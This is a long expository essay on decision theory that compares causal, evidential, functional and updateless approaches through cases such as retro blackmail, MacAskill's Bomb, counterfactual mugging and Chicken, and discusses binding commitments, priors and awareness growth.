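As with rewriting oneself, an EDT agent must get the chance to bind itself before it learns what is in the boxes or how the coin fell, and a CDT agent must get it while it can still influence the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" case shows what happens when a CDT agent can't influence the prediction. A researcher copies the system's original source code, the system then gets a chance to rewrite itself, and the researcher decides only afterwards whether to release a virus.

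The system would do best to rewrite itself to refuse, since the researcher could tell from the original code that it was going to do this. But a CDT agent regards the researcher's copy as beyond its control. If the copy indicates that the system will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and a system that has rewritten itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The CDT agent therefore declines to rewrite itself. If it is certain that the copy would decline too, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

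### Whether losses without binding count

CDT and EDT agents do badly in all four cases when they cannot bind themselves, and well when they can do so early enough. One response is to blame their circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne took this view of Eve, who loses Eden by taking infinitely many pieces of Satan's apple. Meacham turns their view into the *Binding Principle*: if a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against the theory. The three had not stated this outright, but one of them, speaking only for himself, confirmed to Meacham that it was what he meant.

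Causal decision theorists can answer the old argument over who ends up rich with Gibbard and Harper's transparent boxes and Arntzenius's baseball bets, where EDT agents do badly. But an EDT agent that can bind itself in time does well in both, so if the Binding Principle is true, neither case counts against EDT. Binding still doesn't help a CDT agent whose predictor acted before the agent was born. So a causal decision theorist who uses the principle to excuse Eve's loss also gives up two of the best replies to the evidential decision theorist.

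Retro blackmail creates a similar difficulty. The agent does have a chance to bind itself, but CDT leads it to decline, so one cannot use the Binding Principle to excuse the loss.

The principle does help CDT with another kind of problem. In Gibbard and Harper's "Death in Damascus", Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit tomorrow and will be waiting there. Whenever the man leans towards Damascus, he has reason to think he would live longer in Aleppo, and vice versa. Meacham adapts a version by Reed Richter in which the man starts in the desert halfway between the two. Each city is an hour away, nightfall is in five hours, and jackals will eat anyone still outside after dark. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. He wanders for four hours, hungry and thirsty, and then hurries to whichever city is nearer. If he could bind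 himself to a city at the start, he would spend those hours in a tavern instead of wandering.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle despite its convenience. An agent who can bind itself has more options than one who can't, so it faces a different problem, and acting well in that problem doesn't excuse acting badly in the original one. He compares the principle to a similar defence of CDT in Death in Damascus. If the man could choose his city by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving and no reason to keep changing his mind. Such a coin would be useful, as omniscience would be, but that gives no guidance to a man without one.

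He does accept a weaker principle, that it is unfair to blame a decision rule for a bad result if *no* rule could avoid that result without binding. This principle does not protect CDT and EDT in the cases that Arntzenius and his colleagues describe, because committal decision theory avoids disaster there without binding. An agent that follows the theory takes a finite number of pieces of the apple and stays in Eden.

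This argument is convincing against treating the inability to bind oneself as an excuse in every case, but it does less to show that the unbound agent ought to pay. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne could drop the principle and say that each of Eve's choices was right given what she could affect, so her ruin is not evidence of a mistake. Meacham asks only that the losses count as demerits, to be weighed against other demerits such as the alcoholic's trip to the bar. How much they weigh depends on whether one thinks it is worse to lose predictably or to give up money one can see.

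### Separating two disagreements

MacDermott and colleagues show that the table's apparent contest between old theories that lose and new ones that win combines two separate disagreements, one about how to relate a choice to the rest of the world and the other about whether to update on the evidence before choosing.

A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can include a node for the mechanism behind each variable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act has a node, and so does the decision rule that produces it. An accurate prediction depends on the rule. A CDT agent considers setting the act directly, which cuts the act off from the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. An EDT agent treats the act as evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction and the money, unless it can already see what the predictor did. An updateless agent considers changing the rule and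 leaves what it has observed out of the calculation, so the rule can still affect what is in the box.

Both changes are necessary. If an agent evaluates whole decision rules but still takes the full box as given, it gets the million under every rule, so the best rule is to take the thousand as well. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues prefer the term "updateless" to "policy selection".

Each of the three ways of relating choices to the world can be combined with updating or with not updating, which gives six theories. The table also includes a "twin" case, in which an agent and an exact copy must each cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

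| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, a theory's choice depends only on whether it updates. The three theories that update take both boxes, and the three that don't update take only one. In the twin case, updating makes no difference because the agent observes nothing before it chooses. If the copy cooperates with probability p, a CDT agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An EDT agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

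Believing that an agent should keep to its earlier policy therefore doesn't require accepting FDT's unusual view of causation. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to differ only on problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, and an agent can learn the probabilities it needs for updateless EDT by observation.

The table's result for updateless CDT depends on how the predictor works. The theory takes one box because the graph has an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the prediction. If the predictor instead worked from a copy made earlier, changing the agent's rule now would not physically affect the prediction, and the case would resemble the twin case. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly find that a version of CDT that chooses policies still pays the retro blackmailer.

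The row for FDT with updating also seems to conflict with Arbital's account of TDT, on which an agent that updates still pays the driver. The two differ in what the agent holds fixed. In MacDermott and colleagues' theory, the agent asks what its choice would lead to *given* that the box is full, so the box stays full whatever it chooses. Arbital's traveller accepts that if he were going to refuse, he would not be in town. He updates in the sense that he learns where he is, but he doesn't treat his location as fixed when he chooses. This makes TDT harder to classify as either updating or updateless, though the mugging shows that it isn't fully updateless.

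### Doubts about being inside the prediction

A CDT agent might make some of the same choices while updating on everything it sees, if it is unsure who and where it is. Soares and Fallenstein remark that an updateless agent behaves as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates what happens when a CDT agent takes seriously the possibility that it is only part of a prediction.

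Suppose Newcomb's predictor works by running a perfect simulation of the agent. An agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulated one. If it is simulated, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. With even odds, and assuming that it cares about the real agent's winnings, taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

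To model a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, Cooper and colleagues imagine that she tosses a coin. On tails she simulates the agent, and on heads she decides at random whether to fill the box. The agent might therefore be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. A method called "thirding" gives each situation a probability of one third because they occur equally often on average. Taking one box then has an expected advantage of about $332,667. A rival method, "halfing", keeps the probability of heads at 50% and gives the simulation a probability of one quarter. Taking one box still has an expected advantage of $249,250.

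The choice of method matters for the general result. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that when an agent's exact copies make some of the choices, a CDT agent using thirding can accept any policy that is best *ex ante*. In this literature, a CDT agent can accept a policy if it sees no gain in departing from it in the current choice, given that it expects to follow it everywhere else. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to parties that merely resemble or predict the agent. It holds whenever such a party behaves as if it sampled the agent's choice a fixed number of times and then acted on the sample according to a fixed rule, perhaps with some randomness. Mathematically, the probabilities of the party's acts must be polynomials in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues have other methods for relationships that don't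 fit this form, but all of them require at least that the other party's behaviour vary continuously with the agent's policy.

The best policy is only one of those the agent could accept, however. In one example, Dorothea must decide how likely she is to cooperate with her twin Theodora, whose behaviour follows Dorothea's imperfectly. Three policies pass the test for a CDT agent:

| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Her expected payoff |
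|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best one available to her, and the middle one is the worst. A CDT agent who expected to follow the worst policy would see no reason to change it.

Cooper and colleagues define the "best" policy as an evidential decision theorist would, as the one it would be the best news to learn one has. Their main results concern an agent that cannot vary its policy with what it sees, and they leave differing observations to an appendix. To apply the idea to Nesov's case anyway, suppose Omega simulates the agent being told "tails" only when the coin has landed heads. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be real or simulated, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. But the simulated agent would be hearing something false, which seems to conflict with Omega's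 perfect honesty.

The argument is harder to apply to the desert case, because a driver who judges by blushes and tone of voice doesn't seem to be simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify even with a prediction that involves no simulation, because it matches what the agent will do. A traveller who doesn't believe this, and is certain he is in a real town, will still refuse to pay the fare if he follows CDT.

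## Whether a general disposition against updating is damage

If a traveller who wants a ride home can make a binding promise, he can commit himself to paying this one driver and make all his other choices as before, without adopting a new theory of choice. He could also become someone who always follows the policy that looked best beforehand, whatever he learns later. Either change gets him home for the $1,000 fare. But the general disposition also determines what he will do in situations he has never thought about, and some of those are much worse than losing $1,000.

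### How much to commit to

The narrowest commitment covers one specific plan, such as paying this driver in town. The traveller has to know what the driver wants and when, and he can add any exceptions he likes, such as not paying if she robs him on the way. If he misjudges something, he loses a fare. The promise doesn't help him in any other situation.

A wider commitment covers a class of cases, such as all dealings with people who act on a prediction of what the agent will do. The agent no longer has to foresee each case but must still recognise one when it arises, which can be difficult. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) raises this difficulty as an objection to functional decision theory (FDT). A predictor might simulate nobody and know only that Scots tend to take one of Newcomb's boxes and the English tend to take both. On what MacAskill considers the most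 natural reading of FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the theory's followers take both boxes.

He also imagines a physical condition that tends both to make people take one box and to put money in the opaque box. FDT again recommends taking both. But if another agent notices the condition and fills the box, FDT would presumably recommend taking just one. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that this detail should matter so much, particularly since the observer could be made simpler and simpler until it is hardly an agent at all. He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may be computing something different, or people there may use the minus sign for positive numbers.

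Someone drafting a commitment can stipulate which people it covers, for example only those who have explained what they predicted and why. A theory of rational choice has to justify where it draws the line, so these objections are a more serious problem for FDT than for someone drafting a commitment.

The broadest commitment is to do whatever the agent would have chosen in advance, given its prior. It requires only a prior and a way of calculating from it, so the agent doesn't have to list the cases the commitment covers or set a boundary around them.

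| Commitment | What it gains | What it risks | What the agent must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named plan | The benefit of that plan | The cost of that plan if things turn out badly | The case itself, before anyone predicts the agent's response |
| A class of cases | Also cases of that kind that come up too late for a promise | A terrible case that nobody thought to exclude | How to recognise the class, and that it pays overall |
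| Everything the prior would have wanted | Also cases that nobody had imagined | Any loss, including death, that the prior made improbable enough | No particular case, but the prior has to be sound |

### The charge, and the bomb

Knowledge is useful to an agent because it can change what the agent does. An agent with the general disposition may know that it is safe, or that the coin landed tails, and still act as it would have if it did not know. More evidence will not help, because its beliefs are already correct. Reflection will not help either, because an updateless agent judges its own disposition from the same prior and finds no reason to change it. The rescue does not justify this damage to the traveller's judgement, because a promise to one driver would have got him home and left the rest of it intact.

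MacAskill's case *Bomb* illustrates the charge. A man must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated him to predict his choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The man is the last person in the universe and has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict his behaviour again.

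Causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) both have him pay $100 and live. FDT has him take Left. By the prior, a policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left brings a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death. If L is the value of his life in dollars, Left is the better policy when

10⁻²⁴ × L < $100,

that is, unless his life is worth more than $10²⁶. This is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year.

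The case doesn't depend on such an extreme error rate. If a life is worth $1,000,000, as in the desert, Left is the better policy whenever the predictor errs less than once in 10,000 times. Suppose she errs once in a million and tests a million people. If they are all disposed to take Right, they pay $100 million in total. If they are all disposed to take Left, about one of them burns to death and the others pay nothing. Plenty of people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to save $100, and may do so whenever they drive across town for a bargain. But a driver who accepts the risk of a crash still brakes when a lorry pulls out. The man facing the boxes can get the $100 saving at that low risk only if he would take Left even when he knows it will kill him, and this makes his disposition look like damage.

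MacAskill bases his verdict on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything by arguing that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle would work for near-certainty.

The principle is hard to deny in the abstract, but anyone who accepts it has already rejected updateless choice, because it also forbids paying the driver in town and leaving the visible $1,000 in the transparent boxes. MacAskill is happy with that result, and suggests using CDT to evaluate acts, dispositions and kinds of people separately. It may then be right to be someone who pays even though paying is irrational. This is close to Parfit's rational irrationality, though MacAskill avoids the phrase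 because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

### What the simulation saw

A reader of MacAskill's critique noticed that the case doesn't specify whether the simulated man sees a bomb. Suppose he sees an empty Left box. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb, which is what updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. The simulated man takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves it empty. If she makes her one mistake in a trillion trillion and puts a bomb there, the real man takes Right, pays $100 and lives.

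The theories disagree only if the predictor predicts what the man would do on seeing a bomb. The same reader conceded that this version counts against UDT as a theory for human beings. A man looking at the bomb cannot tell whether he is the simulation. If he cares only about himself, and not about another man for whom he is the test run, he gains nothing by taking Left. UDT requires him to care about his copies. The reader thought this was less of a problem for AI systems, which people don't have to make selfish in this way.

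### A dollar for a blackmailer

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gets the same reaction from a case without a dead predictor. A man's indiscretion would ruin him if it came out, and he can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man is certain that he will never be in such a situation again. FDT tells him to refuse, because someone who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to have been. Schwarz calls the recommendation insane, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

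*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* defends refusal by assuming that the blackmailer errs once in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) cases and that exposure would cost $1,000,000. Under these assumptions, someone disposed to pay almost certainly loses $1, while someone disposed to refuse has an expected loss of $10⁻⁹⁴. It recommends asking which decision theory one would want to use, given that one might meet a blackmailer.

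Schwarz thinks the answer depends on how one measures success. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who follow CDT do much better. If one also counts how often people are blackmailed, those who follow FDT can do better, and he agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count it. But even the engineer might not choose FDT, because someone could be punishing its followers by giving them only bad options. In a reply to a reader, Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he says he can't prove it is the right one.

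The disagreement is therefore about whether the way someone got into a situation affects what he should do there. Schwarz thinks it generally does not. A LessWrong reader called dxu argued that it does, because the man being blackmailed might exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's mind, and refusing makes this likely. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

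Another of Schwarz's cases, *Procreation*, involves no blackmailer or predictor. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that life with a child is worth 10 to him, life without one 50, and never existing 0. If FDT recommended having children, he would certainly exist. If it recommended against having them, there would be a 10% chance that his father had him anyway. Under FDT, the expected value of having a child is therefore 10 and that of not having one is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so FDT recommends having the child. But he already exists, so he would get 50 rather than 10 by not having one.

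One reader objected that the example fails if every generation has to reason this way, since an ancestor without this worry would have refused to have children. Schwarz answered that it is enough if the father probably made the same choice as the son. He could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better here. The case counts specifically against the widest kind of commitment. Nobody makes a promise before he exists, so a man who binds himself only by promises, or only in dealings with predictors, can remain childless.

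Schwarz would rather change what an agent cares about. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail can follow CDT and still refuse, and people who know this about him will rarely try to blackmail him. Similarly, two prisoners who each care about the other's sentence will both stay silent. Schwarz says that if he wanted to build an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care what happens to others. This agent would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

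This is a serious alternative, since pride and honesty are much of what makes real people keep their commitments. But the proud man is still ruined over $1 when the blackmailer approaches him by mistake, just as the FDT agent is, and the only difference is that he prefers ruin to paying.

### Learning everything and changing course selectively

Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent learns by responding to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. He rejects the idea that such an agent refuses to learn or is afraid of information, and says it never needs to stay ignorant unless somebody perversely punishes it for knowing things. He adds that being updateless keeps information from harming an agent, because no fact it learns can lead it to act against its earlier plan.

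Suppose someone's prior was that he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. MacAskill objected that an agent who judges by the prior would have to choose avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind the results on self-modification, replied in the comments that the prior ranks policies, and that a policy can depend on what the agent finds out. The best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich he turns out to prefer, so the updateless agent eats hummus, just as the updateless gambler used the racing tip.

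Demski is right about the sandwich, so the broadest version of the charge that refusing to update is damage fails. An updateless agent still responds to what it observes. It behaves like an agent that updates, except where its response to one observation affects how likely that observation was or what happens if it observes something else.

The man in front of the bomb is in one of those exceptional cases. Demski does not find the verdict bizarre even there, because taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a procedure that reliably puts agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do across everything the procedure might produce. In *Bomb*, nearly everyone who would take Left finds it empty. MacAskill is not convinced that people should be judged by how they would do in possible worlds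 they are not in. Demski's rule is more useful to a designer, who has to answer for every agent the procedure might produce, than to the man, who can see that the bomb is in Left.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to both sides. He would happily pay the driver, even in a version meant to remove any sense of gratitude, where the driver is a mean, unconscious machine that requires him to burn the money and destroys itself before he reaches the cash machine. If he could strap a bomb to his arm in the desert that would go off unless he paid, he would. But it seems odd to him to need the bomb when he could learn to keep commitments instead. He also notes that a friend who could see into Newcomb's opaque box would always advise taking both boxes. Anyone who takes one box is already ignoring what a better-informed friend would say, so still taking one box after seeing the contents oneself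 is a smaller step than it looks.

Carlsmith then considers a button that would destroy the world. Aliens want to enslave humanity but need the world intact, and they will stay away if they predict that he would press the button once they invaded. They predict that he wouldn't, so they invade. A commitment to press it would have been valuable beforehand, but pressing it now would destroy everything to prevent an invasion that has already happened. He does not think such cases refute updateless choice, but he worries that unless a rule against guaranteed losses limits an agent's options, almost any act might follow from some suitable earlier point of view. He suspects that much of the remaining argument is over whether to call the act "rational", since everyone agrees that it is good to be able to commit.

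This seems right about the driver, but for someone who hears of an offer only after the prediction, the disagreement is still about what to do.

### One commitment to cover everything

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (Schmied 2026) tries to keep the useful part of FDT without claiming that its strangest acts are rational. Everyone agrees that a person who can bind himself against a blackmailer beforehand should do so. Schmied proposes making one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

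Schmied applies this to a modified case called *Bomb\**, in which the predictor asked what the man would do on seeing the bomb. Taking Right now means spending hours cleaning up after a glitter bomb instead of paying $100. The man works out that his earlier self would have accepted a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to avoid the cleaning. He weeps and reaches for Right, but finds that he can't betray his past self, so he takes Left and dies. Taking Left is no less harmful to him than before, but it is easier to imagine a person doing it out of loyalty than because he believes it will save him some cleaning. Schmied leaves it as an empirical question whether real people could keep such a commitment with their lives at stake.

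Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but a commitment that would have been good to make earlier may not be worth making now. CDT recommends binding oneself only while one can still influence the prediction, and in *Bomb\** the predictor is long dead. Schmied replies that this difference hardly matters for humans in practice, because nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough. That may be true, but then the case for the commitment depends on an empirical fact and is not a tautology.

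Wei Dai, who devised UDT, objected in the comments to Schmied's post. He would not concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out a more elegant account in which they simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that the proposal was mainly a way to start conversations with sceptics, and that commitment could also be described as a second facet of rationality. Dai wondered whether winning people over this way would leave them more confused later. Schmied does not believe that the reframing ultimately works, because justifying the great commitment leads back to metaphysical questions about what is real.

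Two other readers had more practical worries. The post invites its readers to make the great commitment together on a count of three. One reader reported that part of his mind began trying to, while another part screamed that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through. Another asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 in every game where two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. He was joking, but unlike a person who promises a driver $1,000, he had no way to look up what he had committed himself to.

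### Cases that nobody foresaw

If an agent can bind itself at all, a series of specific commitments can often do as well as the general one, and without any foresight. The traveller has never imagined this driver, but he meets her before she makes up her mind, so he can promise on the spot. The same is true of any rescuer, trading partner or billionaire with a vial of toxin who announces the terms first.

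A specific promise fails when the agent learns of the arrangement too late, after the transparent boxes have been filled or left empty, or after the blackmailer has made his prediction. A commitment to a class of cases can cover these if the agent made it early enough. It can also contain exceptions, such as "never if it would kill me". In *Bomb*, a man with this exception pays $100 to take Right. If he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that he will ever face such a choice, the exception has an expected cost of a hundredth of a cent.

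A class of cases is harder to cover when the agent has never thought of it. Schmied argues that cultivating good dispositions falls short of the great commitment in that case, and gives the example of Nesov's counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. In Carlsmith's version, Omega looks at a digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $1,000. If it is even, Omega pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $1,000. By the same calculation as for Nesov's coin, being disposed to pay is worth $499,500 to someone who doesn't know the digit.

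If Omega uses the millionth digit of pi, a person who has heard of such offers but never looked up the digit can commit in advance to paying, and a disposition to pay does as well as the widest commitment. But suppose Omega uses the first digit after the decimal point, which is 1. Most people learned that digit at school, long before they heard of Omega, so becoming someone who pays never looked worthwhile to them. Only the widest commitment could make them pay, and only if they judge it from a prior that leaves the digit uncertain.

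The table compares the three commitments, assuming that the agent adopted the class commitment before anyone predicted its behaviour.

| Case | One promise at a time | Dealings with predictors, except at the cost of a life | Everything the prior would have wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the desert | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one |
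| Blackmail for $1 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Mugging on the millionth digit of pi | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging on the first digit of pi | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays, if the prior leaves the digit open |
| *Bomb\**, with the bomb visible | Takes Right | Takes Right | Takes Left |

The class commitment gets most of the benefit and avoids the fire. For an agent that mostly meets drivers and blackmailers, the widest commitment therefore does count as damage, because a narrower one would have done nearly as well. But the exception for the agent's own life sometimes gives up more of the benefit. Carlsmith's aliens would invade a world whose defenders were known to make that exception, and anyone able to kill the agent could coerce it by threatening to do so. An agent with many such enemies might have to drop the exception and accept that it will sometimes die when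 a threat fails.

The widest commitment also covers situations nobody had imagined, and these may not be favourable. Someone who never thought of Omega also never thought of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. He can't tell in advance which he is more likely to meet, so whether he gains from the wider commitment depends on how well his prior handles possibilities he had not considered.

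## Choosing when to commit and from which beliefs

An agent that commits early can influence people who have not yet predicted what it will do, but it has to choose the commitment while it knows little. If it waits to learn more, somebody else may commit first, or it may learn something that makes the commitment look pointless. For example, a commitment that depends on the first digit of pi may look pointless to an agent that already knows the digit.

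### What a mistaken prior costs

The game of Chicken shows both dangers. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other by going straight. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, the other driver perfectly predicts how Alice will respond, then moves first. A normal driver swerves if he foresees that Alice would respond to a dare by daring too, and dares if he foresees that she would swerve. A reckless driver always dares. (The figures for the other driver, and for the case where both drivers swerve, are illustrative.)

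If Alice commits to daring whatever she sees, she gets 0 against a normal driver, who swerves, and −10 against a reckless one. If the other driver is reckless with probability p, her expected payoff is −10p. If she doesn't commit, she will swerve once she sees him dare, so both kinds of driver dare and she gets −1. Committing is therefore better when p is below 10%.

Suppose Alice's prior for p is 2%. The commitment then has an expected value of −0.2, so an updateless Alice dares. But if 30% of drivers are reckless, she loses an average of 3 per meeting, three times as much as a driver who looks at the other car and responds. That driver doesn't need a better estimate of p than Alice's, because once the other car is coming straight at him, swerving is best whichever kind of driver is in it.

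Experience would correct Alice's policy only if her prior allowed for different rates of reckless drivers. If she began unsure how common they were, the best policy by her prior might be to dare at first and stop after a certain number of crashes. But if she began certain that 2% of drivers were reckless, she would keep daring no matter how many times she crashed.

Waiting would let her find out first. Say she thinks it three times as likely that 2% of drivers are reckless as that 30% are, which makes p 9% overall. Committing now is worth −0.9, slightly better than −1. If she first learned the true figure, she would commit only if it was 2%, and that is worth

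0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.4.

But while she is finding out, the other driver may commit to daring, and then she will have to swerve. If the probability of this is w, waiting is worth −0.4(1 − w) − w, which is better than the −0.9 from committing immediately as long as w is below five in six. With these numbers, she should commit before finding out only if waiting would very probably let the other driver commit first.

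Proofs that one way of choosing is best tend to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) ranks decision theories by the utility their followers actually get, but its proof that one of them is optimal applies only to agents whose models of the situation are correct.

An agent that distrusts its prior could choose the policy with the best worst case instead. In Chicken it would make no commitment, because its worst payoff is then −1 rather than −10. Statisticians call such rules "minimax", and following one amounts to adopting an especially unfavourable prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) tests these rules by updating that prior on the data and checking whether the acts they prescribe still look best. Rules that minimize the greatest possible regret sometimes prescribe acts that are hard to justify once the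 data are in.

A broader prior is not a complete remedy either. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave some weight to a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to update in the ordinary way. Suppose this world had a probability of 1% and the reward is $1,000,000. Under that prior, refusing to pay Nesov's Omega is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. The agent therefore refuses, although it has always known that it lives on Earth. In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays every time, because the calculation never changes, and after two years it has paid $10,400.

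Demski explores requiring that, for any given fact, an agent eventually act as though it had updated on that fact. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. One objection is that its earlier self would want to remove this feature, since every payment is worth making according to the prior. Demski answers that this is a good reason to remove it only if the prior is good. People who write puzzles stipulate a prior that fits the situation, but a real agent starts with a crude one and has to find out what situation it is in. The later proofs by Demski and colleagues don't resolve the worry that the prior may be bad, since they also take the agent's prior for granted.

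### Possibilities that the prior left out

A prior can also fail by leaving out a possibility. Conditionalization redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already recognises, so it cannot introduce one the agent has never conceived of. Philosophers call the arrival of a new possibility *awareness growth*, as when someone discovers a rule of a board game halfway through playing it.

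Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do after such a discovery. They are concerned with AI systems that might commit themselves before they understand much, but the question applies to anyone who keeps to earlier plans. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This isn't always possible, because the newly discovered rule may forbid the move the plan requires.

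An *open-minded* agent works out what its prior should have been at the outset, had it thought of the new possibility. It then switches to the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. This is different from updating. If Alice first thinks of reckless drivers because one is speeding towards her, she asks how likely she should have thought them before she set out, without counting the approaching car as evidence about its driver.

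Macé and colleagues define two properties such an agent might have. *Ex ante optimality* means following the policy that is best according to the revised prior. *Unexploitability* means that no adversary can profit by making the agent aware of something that leads it to do worse against that adversary than if it had stayed unaware.

Chicken shows that an agent cannot always have both. Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a driver might be reckless. She expects every driver to foresee that she will dare, and to swerve, but this one comes straight on. Only now does she think of reckless drivers, and she decides that she should have given them a probability of one half from the start. (Macé and colleagues use the even split as a deliberately unrealistic illustration.)

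| Alice's policy when she sees a dare and thinks of reckless drivers | Against a normal driver | Against a reckless driver | Value by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare anyway | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

By the revised prior, only swerving is optimal. But a normal driver can foresee that if he dares, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve, so he dares and gets the road. He would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Daring is the only policy that protects her from him, and it is worth −5. If her revised probability of meeting a reckless driver is below 10%, daring is also optimal by the revised prior, but above 10% she must choose between the optimal policy and the one that protects her.

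Macé and colleagues prefer ex ante optimality, and "exploitation" sounds worse than it is here. They point out in reply to a critic that if Alice had known about reckless drivers all along, she would also have chosen to swerve, and normal drivers would have taken the same advantage of her.

The revised prior is a weaker point. Under a popular rule, "reverse Bayesianism", a discovery should not change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. If Alice thought cautious drivers were three times as common as bold ones, she should still think so. But the rule doesn't give her a probability for reckless drivers, and her decision to dare depends on whether that probability is above 10%. Mahtani, and Steele and Stefánsson, have also argued that the rule fails when the discovery is itself evidence about the old possibilities. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of prior open. One of them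 adds, in a comment on Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT*, that an open-minded agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors.

Alice could prepare by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". This might make her slower to commit, but she would still have to decide what to do when a specific possibility turned up. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models such a person, who knows her beliefs may be incomplete and so sees some value in acts that might reveal an outcome she has never conceived of. People who draft agreements can also provide for discoveries in advance. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), participants tell a mediator what they want. The mediator makes them all aware of what any of them had thought of, and they may then elaborate on their reports.

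An open-minded agent may still find reasons to stop reconsidering its policy. Thinking again takes effort, and the agent may expect later reflection to corrupt its beliefs or aims. Other people may also find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment.

### Digits of pi

Some discoveries come from calculation instead of experience. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov keeps the stakes of his original mugging but replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is even.

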